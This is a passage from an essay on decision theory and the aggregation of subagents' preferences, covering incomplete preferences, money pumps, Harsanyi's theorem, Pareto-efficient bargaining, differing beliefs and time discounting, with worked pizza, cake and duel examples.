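Whether the mule has completed its preferences depends on what counts as its behaviour. Gillen, another commenter on both posts, asked whether some utility maximizer with the same beliefs could have produced the observed sequence of actions. If the agent avoids dominated results, one always could have, because we can choose a completion of the agent's preferences that ranks the result it reached at the top. Thornley gave the example of an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to give up A for B+, a sweetened version of B. Gillen replied that this could be a maximizer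 that likes A best and took a detour.

Petersen treats the whole set of plans the agent might have chosen as the relevant evidence. If David and John sometimes choose each of the three surviving plans, a single strict ranking cannot explain their choices, but a ranking that ties all three can. If the pepperoni then became slightly better for both people, the ranking with ties would exclude the plan with anchovy on both evenings, because only the other two plans would have improved. David and John could still choose the excluded plan. This is the same test that distinguishes a gap from indifference, applied to plans.

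A single path is too weak a test of whether a coalition has become a utility maximizer, because David and John could draw lots among the three plans every week and pass each time. Gillen granted that incomplete preferences give better predictions, but thought they didn't help a designer who wanted an agent that behaved differently. If a complete agent could have produced whatever the incomplete one does, the designer might as well build the complete one.

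The lottery among plans doesn't resolve a practical version of Wentworth's point. If one plan covers the pair's whole life, they never start afresh, and anyone who deals with them after the choice sees only one ranking. Wentworth later put the question in terms of revealed preferences, meaning the ranking an observer could infer from what the agent will pay for. An agent with a lasting gap would refuse to pay to move between A and B in either direction, but would pay to move from A to A+. Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on refusals of this kind. Petersen took the bound on trammelling as grounds for optimism, but had not yet worked out how an agent that satisfies DSM and the proposal's other requirements would behave.

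A commenter pointed out that in the first step of the sweetening pump, a far-sighted agent reliably gives up A for B, although it has no preference between them. An observer who saw only this swap could conclude that the agent strictly prefers B. In the full decision tree, the agent is choosing B or A+ over A, and it rules out A only because A+ is better.

### Dominated in each state or dominated as a gamble

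Wentworth also objected that the Caprice rule requires the agent to know which trades it will be offered, as well as plan ahead. In the pizza example, the pair doesn't know whether it will be offered pepperoni after anchovy. Thornley responded by putting the uncertainty into the decision tree and letting the agent compare gambles.

Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know that if they swap it for anchovy, they have a one-in-four chance of being offered pepperoni afterwards. Keeping mushroom gives John 2 points and David 1. Swapping for anchovy, then taking pepperoni if it is offered, gives John an average of 1.5 points and David an average of 2.75. John does worse on average, so as a gamble this plan does not dominate keeping mushroom.

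Gillen disagreed. If the offer comes, the pair ends up with pepperoni, which ranks above mushroom. If it doesn't, they have anchovy, which is unranked against mushroom. The plan to accept both swaps is therefore better in one state and not worse in the other, which Gillen considered enough to make keeping mushroom a dominated strategy. He argued that any other verdict lets the agent invent new preferences about chance events, when only final outcomes should matter. Thornley answered that preferences about gambles can depend on the probabilities of final outcomes as well as on the outcomes themselves.

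Thornley accepted a weaker principle, under which an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Gillen's version counts "unranked" as "at least as good", which can produce cyclic preferences. Francis and Gustafsson give an example with three equally likely states, in which A+ is better than A and B is unranked against both.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
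|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 beats G2 in state 1 and is unranked against it in the other two. Likewise, G2 beats G3 in state 2, and G3 beats G1 in state 3. Gillen's standard therefore produces a cycle, even though all three gambles give each outcome a one-in-three chance. Gillen had suspected that Thornley's example of a cycle depended on treating correlated gambles as independent. This example uses the same states in every comparison, so its cycle can't arise that way.

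Gillen's standard is too strict about the mushroom pizza, but judging state by state can be too lenient. In a problem philosophers call opaque sweetening, an agent chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. Francis and Gustafsson use an agent that has no preference between a career in law, which pays better, and one in poetry, which is more fulfilling, even if one of them comes with an extra dollar.

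| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No sweetening | Lawyer | Poet |
| Flipped sweetening | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two results, so a principle called statewise maximality lets it have no preference between the gambles. But flipped sweetening offers the same chances of the same careers with a dollar added. Under stochastic dominance, the agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of outcomes it likes better, so it must prefer flipped sweetening.

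One argument for statewise maximality is that the agent knows what it would think with full information. It would have no preference after seeing how the coin landed, so it may have none now. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a choice between two gambles, one that gives A+ on heads and A on tails and one that gives the reverse. After the toss, the agent will certainly prefer one gamble's result to the other's, but before the toss it should be indifferent. So an agent that knows what attitude it will have later does not always have a reason to adopt it now.

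Their positive argument assumes that preferences are transitive and that a comparison of two gambles can ignore states in which both give the same result. Suppose three equally likely states give an agent an apple, an orange and poison. Swapping the apple with the poison leaves the chance of getting each unchanged, and the agent can rank apples against poison, so it should be indifferent to the swap. The same goes for the orange and the poison. Three such swaps can make the apple and the orange trade places and return the poison to where it started. The agent should therefore be indifferent about which state gives it which fruit, even if it cannot rank the two. In the careers example, it should likewise be indifferent to swapping heads and tails in the unsweetened gamble, so adding a dollar to both results makes the gamble clearly better.

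A critic could say that the indifference between swapping an apple and poison assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove. Francis and Gustafsson answer that this indifference concerns only outcomes the agent can compare, and nobody had questioned reasoning from the odds in those cases. Rejecting the indifference even there would mean giving up reasoning from the odds almost entirely.

The general argument isn't needed for David and John, because each maximizes expected utility. If they agree on the probabilities, each cares only about his chances of getting each pizza, not about which state he gets it in. Both will then accept the pizza equivalent of flipped sweetening, although one of them may regret it after the coin lands. Stochastic dominance is the right standard for a coalition like this.

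That standard also bears on an argument that Gillen withdrew. Gillen first argued that the prospect of meeting a money pump was reason enough to complete one's preferences in advance, but gave this up because it confused preference gaps with indifference. Gillen then added a choice at the start of the sweetening pump, where the agent could pay a small fee to complete its preferences. Suppose that without paying, the agent would accept B half the time and, having accepted it, would trade it for A+ half the time. It would end up with A half the time and with B and A+ a quarter of the time each. A randomized completion could keep B at a quarter and replace every A with A+, which would be worth a fee. Gillen withdrew this argument too on realizing that an agent following the Caprice rule never keeps A when it knows A+ is coming, so the completion would have nothing to improve.

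The withdrawal is sound when the later offer is certain. When pepperoni follows anchovy only one time in four, two plans are permissible: keeping mushroom, and taking anchovy but refusing pepperoni. The Caprice rule lets the agent choose between permissible plans at random. Suppose David and John draw lots, following the first plan a quarter of the time and the second otherwise. John then expects 1.25 points and David 2.5. If they instead took anchovy and accepted pepperoni whenever it was offered, they would have anchovy just as often but pepperoni in place of mushroom, and each would expect a quarter of a point more. A pair that plans ahead but settles its gaps by lot can therefore still gain from a commitment about which random choices to allow. The commitment need not fill the gap, since keeping mushroom for certain and keeping anchovy for certain would both remain permissible.

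## Why an efficient bargain looks like maximizing a weighted sum

Suppose David and John sign a contract whose result lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other possible contract would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. If contracts may include random draws, a short geometric argument shows that the result also maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, however they bargained.

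### Coin tosses and straight lines

A policy is a full plan for what the coalition will do. Each policy gives David one expected utility and John another, so we can plot it as a point. With the sausage gone and David's utility written first, anchovy is (3, 1), pepperoni (2, 3), mushroom (1, 2) and cheese (0, 0). If the pair chooses between two policies by lottery, their expected utilities are the average of the two points, weighted by each policy's probability. For example, flipping a fair coin between anchovy and pepperoni gives (2.5, 2). The pair can reach any point on the line segment between two policies by varying the odds. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, which means its frontier has no dents.

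For any point P on the frontier, the points better than P for both men form a second convex set, above and to the right of P, and no achievable point lies in it. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. Here the line must pass through P, with everything achievable on or below it. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the better region. Along such a line, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ is constant for some nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂, not both zero. No achievable point lies above the line, so P maximizes that weighted sum. For three or more subagents, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, and the general result is the supporting hyperplane theorem.

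For the pizzas, the frontier is the line from pepperoni to anchovy, and every point on it maximizes the weighted sum when David's weight is two thirds and John's is one third. Only pepperoni maximizes the sum if David's weight is lower, and only anchovy does if it is higher.

Conversely, a policy that maximizes a sum with positive weights is never dominated, because any change that helped one subagent without hurting the other would raise the sum. If one subagent's weight is zero, the policy can be dominated, because that subagent's utility doesn't affect the sum.

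The argument works only if the pair can toss a coin to choose between options. Suppose the only options are worth (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) to them. The compromise is undominated, but no choice of weights ranks it first, because with weights that add up to 1 it always scores 1.5 and one of the other two always scores at least 2. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a PhD student in computer science, makes the general point in *Total utilitarianism is fine* that an option in a dip of the frontier never maximizes a weighted sum. If the pair can toss a coin between the first two options, their expected payoff is (2, 2), which dominates the compromise.

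### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

In the frontier argument, we choose the weights to fit a bargain that David and John have already reached. They could reach a different frontier point every week, and some weights would fit each one, but the geometry doesn't require the weights to stay the same.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. As in the version that Danan and colleagues restate, the members and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The only condition the original needs to connect the group's preferences to the members' is Pareto indifference, which says that if all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's utility function must then be u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where the a's and b are constants (in Mongin's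 1994 formulation).

Pareto indifference alone doesn't guarantee positive weights. A group that ranked all gambles on pizza in the reverse of David's order would satisfy it, with a negative weight on David. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe a variant that excludes such groups by also requiring the group to prefer one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference. The weights can then all be positive.

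Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, but the idea behind the theorem is simple. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility must have the same value for the group. A lottery's value for the group therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. A fair coin toss between two lotteries is worth the average of their values, both to each member and to the group. So the rule that converts the members' expected utilities into the group's must turn averages into averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

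Harsanyi's theorem uses the same weights to rank all lotteries, while the frontier argument concerns only one chosen policy. But the theorem assumes the group already has complete preferences that satisfy independence, which is much of what the contract argument was meant to establish. It also assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2016) stress that it does not extend well to settings where people's probabilities differ.

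### Two decisions and one set of weights

Bargaining itself can give subagents a reason to keep the weights fixed. Suppose two subagents face two decisions, and each gets zero utility from a decision if they fail to agree on it. In the first decision, they can reach any non-negative utilities with u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 2. In the second, they can reach any non-negative utilities with 2u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. Each subagent's total utility is the sum of its utilities from the two decisions.

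Suppose the two subagents settle each decision separately by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. On the first frontier u₁ = 2 − 2u₂, so the product is 2u₂ − 2u₂², which is highest when u₂ is 0.5 and u₁ is 1. The second decision is the mirror image, so u₁ is 0.5 and u₂ is 1.

| Method | First decision | Second decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
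| Nash product in each decision | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| One policy with equal weights | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |

Each bargain is undominated on its own, but the two together are dominated, as when David and John took turns choosing pizzas. In a side deal, subagent 2 could give up 0.5 in the first decision so that subagent 1 gains 1, and subagent 1 could do the same for subagent 2 in the second.

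The same reasoning applies to any number of decisions whose utilities add up. If the total utilities are on the frontier, they maximize some weighted sum. That sum is made up of a weighted sum from each decision, so each decision must maximize its own part under the same weights. Otherwise, changing that decision would raise the overall sum. The separate Nash bargains fit weights of 1 and 2 in the first decision and 2 and 1 in the second, and no single pair of weights fits both.

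Any ratio of weights strictly between 1:2 and 2:1 selects (2, 2), so equal weights are not special here. The subagents would also select (2, 2) if they applied the Nash product once, to the total, so their mistake was to bargain case by case.

The same thing happens if a fair coin decides which of the two decisions the subagents will face. If they wait for the coin and then use the Nash product, they expect 0.75 each, but if they agree on equal weights beforehand, they expect 1 each. A linear rule gives the subagents the same expected utilities whether they settle the matter before or after they learn which problem they face, so the Nash product is not linear. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) proves that if a rule picks one result from every convex set of achievable utilities and is both Pareto optimal and linear, it must maximize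 a weighted sum with fixed weights.

Moral philosophy has a close parallel. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, criticizes a view that gives extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low. Suppose the view ranks options by the sum of the square roots of everyone's expected well-being. After a fair coin toss, Alice and Bob can either have 1 each or take an unequal split. The unequal split gives Alice 1.6 and Bob 0.5 if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Either way, the square roots add up to about 1.97 for the unequal split and 2 for the equal one, so the view recommends the equal split. But before the toss, a plan to take the unequal split however the coin lands gives Alice and Bob an expected 1.05 each, which is more than the 1 each gets from equality.

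The view avoids this result if agents judge each choice by the plan's value at some earlier moment, as resolute choosers would. Gustafsson objects that the choice of moment is arbitrary. If Alice and Bob each count from their own first decision, they fall into the trap again. If everyone counts from the beginning of time, some people may have no well-defined expectation, because they might never have existed. A coalition can use a less arbitrary moment, when its members sign the contract, but they must then keep their promises after the first decision has favored one subagent.

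### Alice's and Bob's cake

AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2025 that weighted sums are too inflexible for coalitions. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to how much of it they get. If they share one cake, the frontier is the straight line on which their utilities add up to 1. A weighted-sum maximizer gives the whole cake to whichever of them has more weight. If the weights are equal, it rates every division equally, so even the smallest incentive could make it move all the cake from one to the other.

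The frontier argument still holds for this case. An even split maximizes the equally weighted sum, but so does every other split. Alice and Bob care a great deal which one they get, so the contract must also include a rule for breaking ties. They can cut the cake in half or, if it cannot be cut, toss a coin. Such rules needn't conflict with fixed weights. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that for two people, the rules that are linear and never select an outcome when another is better for both are exactly the weighted-sum rules with an "egalitarian tie-breaking".

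Sudhir thinks the cake example is persuasive because, in ordinary life, a second slice gives less pleasure than the first. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their shares, the frontier is curved, and equal weights select only the even split. Raising Alice's weight to 0.6 gives her about 69% of the cake instead of all of it.

Even if their utilities are proportional to cake, Alice and Bob may prefer a harsh-looking arrangement in which one of them gets no cake. A commenter on Ngo's post argued that Alice should happily give up all her cake in half of the possible worlds for slightly more than twice as much in the other half. Suppose a fair coin decides whose favourite cake is cheaper, and their shared budget buys either 1.2 of the cheaper cake or 1 of the other. If they always split the budget equally, each expects 0.55 cakes. If they always spend it all on the cheaper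 cake, each expects 0.6.

Ngo agreed, but replied that this kind of deal fails once bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob would both have reasons to exaggerate what their cakes cost and to back out once they knew they would get none. One of Alice's allies might also offer the pair cheaper pies on condition that Alice eats them, and it is unclear whether Bob's share of the budget should then go to Alice.

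A coin toss is harder to avoid when there is one large decision and nothing to divide. A commenter on Garrabrant's essay recalled an example from an old mailing list. One AI cares only about turning at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and another cares only about turning at least 60% of it into staples. Suppose a merged AI would have a 90% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and an 88% chance if it pursued staples. With equal weights it would always pursue paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. If the two AIs first toss a fair coin to choose the merged AI's goal, their chances of success are 45% and 44%, and both will accept if fighting would give them lower chances.

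### Whether a fair group should prefer the coin

An equally weighted sum allows Alice and Bob to toss a coin for the cake, but it never ranks the toss above giving the cake to one of them. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that a fair society might prefer the toss. Consider a government that has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, and is indifferent about which of them receives it. By independence, it must also be indifferent between giving the good to the first citizen outright and tossing a coin for it, because the toss only replaces half the first citizen's certainty of receiving the good with an equally good outcome, the second citizen receiving it. Many people would still prefer the toss, which gives both citizens a chance.

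Epstein and Segal worked out what such a preference implies. They replace independence with two axioms that apply when the group is indifferent between two lotteries. Under the first, swapping the chances of the two lotteries makes no difference to the group, so a draw with chances of one third and two thirds is as good as the reverse. Under the second, the group strictly prefers a fair toss between the two lotteries whenever some members favour one and some the other. Together with continuity and the stronger Pareto condition, these axioms imply that the group maximizes a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. One such function, u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂, gives an outright award a score of 1 and the toss a score of 1.25.

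Garrabrant's married couple violates independence without randomizing its choice. Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and if it falls through, the couple must choose between Atlanta and Boston. Suppose Alice's utilities are 2 for Atlanta and 1 for Boston or California, and Bob's are 1 for Atlanta, 3 for Boston and 10 for California. The couple maximizes the product of their expected utilities. If California is impossible, they choose Boston, because its product is 3 and Atlanta's is 2. If the job offer is still pending, planning on Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice 1.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 9.84. Planning on Boston gives them 1.0 and 8.6, for a product of 8.6. The chance of California already gives Bob so much expected utility that the couple now chooses Atlanta, which Alice prefers.

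When the job falls through, a stranger might try to exploit them by offering to let them swap Atlanta for Boston if they pay a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would turn the offer down, because they are still following the plan they made when California was possible. *On Money-Pump Arguments* generalizes this defence. The usual money pumps rely on the assumption that what is rational at one point in a decision tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, and an agent that keeps to its original plan rejects that assumption.

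Another response is to count fairness as part of the outcome. "Atlanta after losing the California job" may be a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", and "cake after a fair toss" different from "cake by decree". The couple's choices then need not violate independence. But if Alice and Bob themselves care only about who eats the cake, both are indifferent between cake by decree and the same cake after a toss, and Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. The redescription therefore works within Harsanyi's theorem only if at least one member cares about the procedure. *Total utilitarianism is fine* accepts this consequence, arguing that if Alice and Bob want a fair outcome, their utility functions should have included fairness from the start. Redescribing outcomes also has a drawback, which is that almost any behaviour can be made to fit expected-utility maximization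 if the outcomes include enough history.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defends the axioms more firmly. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for what a benevolent AI should aim at.) It argues that twice as much utility does not mean twice as much goodness, so our intuitions about sharing goodness fairly may be wrong about utility, and we should drop them when they conflict with the axioms. This is a good reason to be cautious about adding a term for equality to the sum. It is a weaker objection to Diamond's example, which needs only a government that is indifferent between two citizens and prefers to toss a coin. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that valuing artificial lotteries leads to very counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call this argument cogent but do not accept it.

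For a coalition, it matters more that the members' own interests already favour a plan on the frontier, whatever the group thinks about fairness. Both of the couple's plans are on the frontier. The one they chose maximizes a weighted sum that gives Alice's utility a little more than twice the weight of Bob's, and they can use the same weights for every later decision. Their violation of independence appears only if we compare this choice with the one they would have made if California had never been possible. They can therefore use fairness to set the weights, or the odds of a coin toss that sets them, and then leave it out of later decisions. A couple that worked out what was fair afresh each time would risk the loss in Gustafsson's example.

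### Must two merging AIs end on the frontier?

A commenter on Ngo's post defended the standard view with the case of two AIs that merge into one. If their expected utilities from the merger were not on the frontier, they could agree on a better merger. Bargaining decides which point on the frontier they choose, and a merger that reaches the frontier produces a maximizer of some weighted sum of their utilities. The AIs can build that maximizer directly where the frontier is curved, but they may need to flip a coin to decide which maximizer to build where it is flat.

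Sudhir agreed with most of this but thought the part about coins was backwards, and that the AIs would need a coin only at a corner of the frontier, where several lines touch the same point and several sets of weights fit. The commenter replied that all those weights lead to the same result at a corner, so the AIs have nothing to toss for. The (2, 2) policy in the two-decision example is such a corner. On a flat stretch, the weights that fit the agreed point also fit every other point on the stretch, as with the cake. The AIs can toss a coin to choose which end their maximizer will aim for, with the coin biased so that the expected result is the agreed point. But if the flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve, no weights single out its endpoint, and the AIs can only get as close to it as they like.

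The commenter is right about the geometry. Ngo added that Harsanyi's theorem describes an agent with one weighted average of utilities, not a lottery over several, so a coalition that still has to toss a coin to choose its weights is not such an agent. It can become one after the toss.

Ngo's main reply was about how the merger would happen. In a marriage, each partner makes some decisions alone. One may book a holiday while the other agrees to work that week, which leaves the couple off the Pareto frontier. They could reach it if one became a dictator who took the other's utility into account, but the other would be foolish to trust the dictator to keep doing so. Both may therefore prefer to keep some power and accept an occasional wasted holiday. Ngo concluded that such coalitions need a different standard of rationality from Pareto optimality.

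Sudhir objected that this confuses mechanisms with outcomes. A weighted sum describes the result of a good arrangement, and nobody thinks the members can reach that result just by reporting their utilities and adding them up. On this view, internal friction makes a coalition less like a single agent, but efficiency is still the right standard.

Much of the disagreement depends on which policies count as achievable. If neither partner will accept a dictator, the frontier excludes the policies that require one. The partners can still choose the best arrangement that both will accept. If they can draw lots between such arrangements, the supporting line still exists, and their choice maximizes a weighted sum among them. But these weights apply only to the choice of arrangement. The holiday and the work shift are separate decisions made within it, and there may be no single set of weights that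 makes both the right choice.

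## Subagents with different beliefs or different patience

Suppose Alice and Bob both want a cake they cannot cut, and it is worth 1 to each of them. If they toss a coin that both believe is fair, each expects 0.5. They can do better if they disagree about the weather. If Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and Bob thinks it is 0.2, they can agree that Alice gets the cake if it rains and Bob gets it if it stays dry. Each of them then expects 0.8.

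The frontier argument still works if we plot each policy using Alice's expected utility under her own probabilities and Bob's under his. Every policy on the frontier still maximizes a weighted sum, but the sum now mixes two sets of probabilities. Let w be Alice's share of the weight. If it rains, giving the cake to Alice adds 0.8w to the sum, and giving it to Bob adds 0.2(1 − w). If it stays dry, these amounts are 0.2w and 0.8(1 − w). The bet on the weather therefore maximizes the sum for any w between 0.2 and 0.8.

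### Influence moves to the better predictor

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the general rule. Suppose a machine acts for Alice and Bob and has seen some history h of observations. We can split the weighted sum into one part for each history the machine might have seen by then. The part for h is

w · P_A(h) · E_A(h) + (1 − w) · P_B(h) · E_B(h).

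Here P_A(h) is the probability Alice gave in advance to those observations, given what the machine did, and E_A(h) is the utility she would expect after seeing them. P_B(h) and E_B(h) are the same for Bob. What the machine does after h affects only this part, so an efficient policy must maximize it. The machine therefore evaluates an action's benefit to each member using that member's own beliefs, and multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the machine's observations.

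Only the ratio of the weights matters. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and each thinks rain is equally likely every day, regardless of the weather on other days. The ratio is 4 to 1 in Alice's favour after one rainy day and 64 to 1 after three, and each dry day divides it by 4. If they always agreed on the probabilities, the ratio would never change, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

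The proof uses an imaginary coin toss, whose result is hidden from the machine. With probability w the machine is in a world with Alice's probabilities and utilities, and with probability 1 − w it is in one with Bob's. The machine's expected utility is then the weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, and its updated probability of being in Alice's world is her new share of the weight. This ordinary Bayesian updating changes how much weight the machine gives to each person's goals as well as to their forecasts.

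A machine with fixed, equal weights could reproduce the bet on the weather by accident. Giving the cake to either person scores the same, so the machine might happen to use the weather to break the tie. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) rules this out with a cake that the machine can halve. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 27. A machine with fixed weights always halves the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, and both then expect 20. If her share is outside that range, one person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. At the two boundaries the machine can break ties by colour, but one person still expects at most 20.

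Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule. It moves around a grid with two kinds of goal, one for each person it serves. The first person thinks every move succeeds, and the second thinks a move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for the second person's goal, then turned towards the first person's after eight successes in a row. Each success multiplied the ratio of the first person's weight to the second's by 1/0.8, so eight successes multiplied it by about 6. In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed. The first person had given failure probability zero, so their weight fell to zero at once and could never recover.

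Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing side's expectations at each step by running 100 simulations from each position under that side's beliefs. The second person's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. A member in that position has a motive to break the deal.

### One weighted sum, but no single belief

The pair still has a utility function in the sense that its ranking of whole policies at the start satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because a coin toss between two policies is worth the average of their values. We can also give the pair a single probability of rain if we let the value of an outcome depend on the weather, which economists call state-dependent utility. With equal weights and a 0.5 chance of rain, giving Alice the cake is worth 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't, and these values are swapped for Bob.

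This is an odd description of two people who don't care about the weather, and others fit equally well. If we set the chance of rain at 0.9 and multiplied the values in the rain by 5/9 and those in the dry by 5, the pair would make all the same choices. So its choices reveal an interest in facts that neither member cares about, but not what it believes about rain. Critch and Russell give the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, which means that whoever holds the money for them needs to find out the year.

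Leonard Savage's stricter account of expected utility requires one probability function and a utility function that depends only on outcomes. A group whose members disagree about probabilities can rarely meet these requirements. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, adopts any belief they all share, and always makes Pareto optimal decisions. They proved that such a group must copy one member's beliefs. Philippe Mongin proved a related result for Savage's framework in 1995.

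Suppose the pair in the cake example has a single probability q of rain, and assigns fixed values a and b to Alice's and Bob's getting the cake, and zero to nobody getting it. Compare two offers: Alice gets the cake if it rains, or she gets it with probability 0.8 in a draw whose odds both accept. Alice is indifferent because she thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, and Bob is indifferent because he gets nothing either way. By Pareto indifference the pair must be indifferent too, so qa = 0.8a. The same reasoning applied to offers of cake for Bob, who thinks the probability of rain is 0.2, gives qb = 0.2b. Since q can't be both 0.8 and 0.2, either a or b must be zero, which means the pair ignores one of its members. Critch's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use a single q.

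Loosening Savage's requirements doesn't necessarily help. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility theorem for groups whose preferences are more general and can reflect members' beliefs more flexibly.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the Pareto condition instead. They give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, so both can want the duel only if their beliefs contradict each other. Their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues call such agreement spurious unanimity, a term they take from Mongin, and argue that society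 need not respect it.

Elections can produce it too. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote for a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply Pareto indifference only to gambles whose odds everyone accepts. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, Alice and Bob as a pair would put the chance of rain at 0.5 and be indifferent between the coin and the bet on the weather.

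This is a good answer to what a society should endorse, but the contract argument is about what subagents will sign. Gilboa and colleagues say they object only to using the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not to the duel itself. Alice and Bob both want the bet, so if a contract were based on their averaged beliefs, there would still be another contract they both preferred. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own in response. If they haven't, talking about the forecast might end the disagreement, and with it their reason to bet. Their machine may also know more than they do. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) argues that in that case settling their bets gives a socially worse result, and that it would be better to bring their beliefs together.

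Other papers propose different limits on which unanimous preferences a group must respect. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count a trade as an improvement only if everyone wants it and a single belief, if they all held it, would justify it for each of them. The bet on the weather fails this test, because it is better than the coin for Alice only if the chance of rain is above 0.5, and for Bob only if it is below 0.5. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that unanimity can be spurious even when the members share the same set of probabilities, and proposes respecting agreement among members who have the same tastes. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), restricting the Pareto condition to agreed odds can bind the group to a preference that every member would drop if they pooled their private information.

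Averaging beliefs also causes trouble when the group learns something new, because the result can depend on whether it averages before or after updating. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with another version of the duel. The first gentleman wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The first man assigns a probability of 0.85 to himself being stronger, 0.05 to the second man being stronger and 0.1 to the second man having a better weapon. The second man assigns 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7 to the same possibilities, so the averages are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both then learn that there is no better weapon. If the group updates its averages by Bayes' rule, it gives the first man a 0.83 chance of being stronger. If the men update separately and the group averages the results, it gets 0.72. The group values a win by the first man at 0.5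 and a win by the second at −2, so it favours the duel on the first calculation (expected value 0.08) and opposes it on the second (−0.19).

Dietrich solves this by multiplying the members' probabilities for each possibility, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The order then makes no difference, and the group gives the first man a 0.80 chance either way. Dietrich proves that, given continuity and a very weak Pareto condition, only rules of this type, with weighted sums for values and weighted geometric averages for beliefs, let a group maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. A group can therefore do both, but only by giving up some bets that all its members want.

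### Members who discount the future differently

Subagents may agree on every probability and still disagree about how much to discount the future. A discount factor is what a point of utility next period is worth relative to a point now. Suppose two members have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and equal weights, and both receive whatever the group gets. To the group, a point next period is worth (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, and a point the period after that is worth (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. So the group's discount factor is 0.70 for the first period and 0.53/0.70, or about 0.76, for the second. It approaches 0.9 for later periods, because the impatient member gives almost no weight to utility that far away.

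If this group can have 8 points now or 11 next period, it takes the 8, because the 11 are worth only 7.7. If both options come a period later, it prefers the 11, which are worth 5.83, to the 8, which are worth 5.6. But if it weights its members equally again when that period arrives, it will switch to the 8.

Pitis shows how much an agent can lose this way. In the example, an agent wants both to play and to work. Each day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted play value and its discounted work value.

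| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up with the worst plan of the four.

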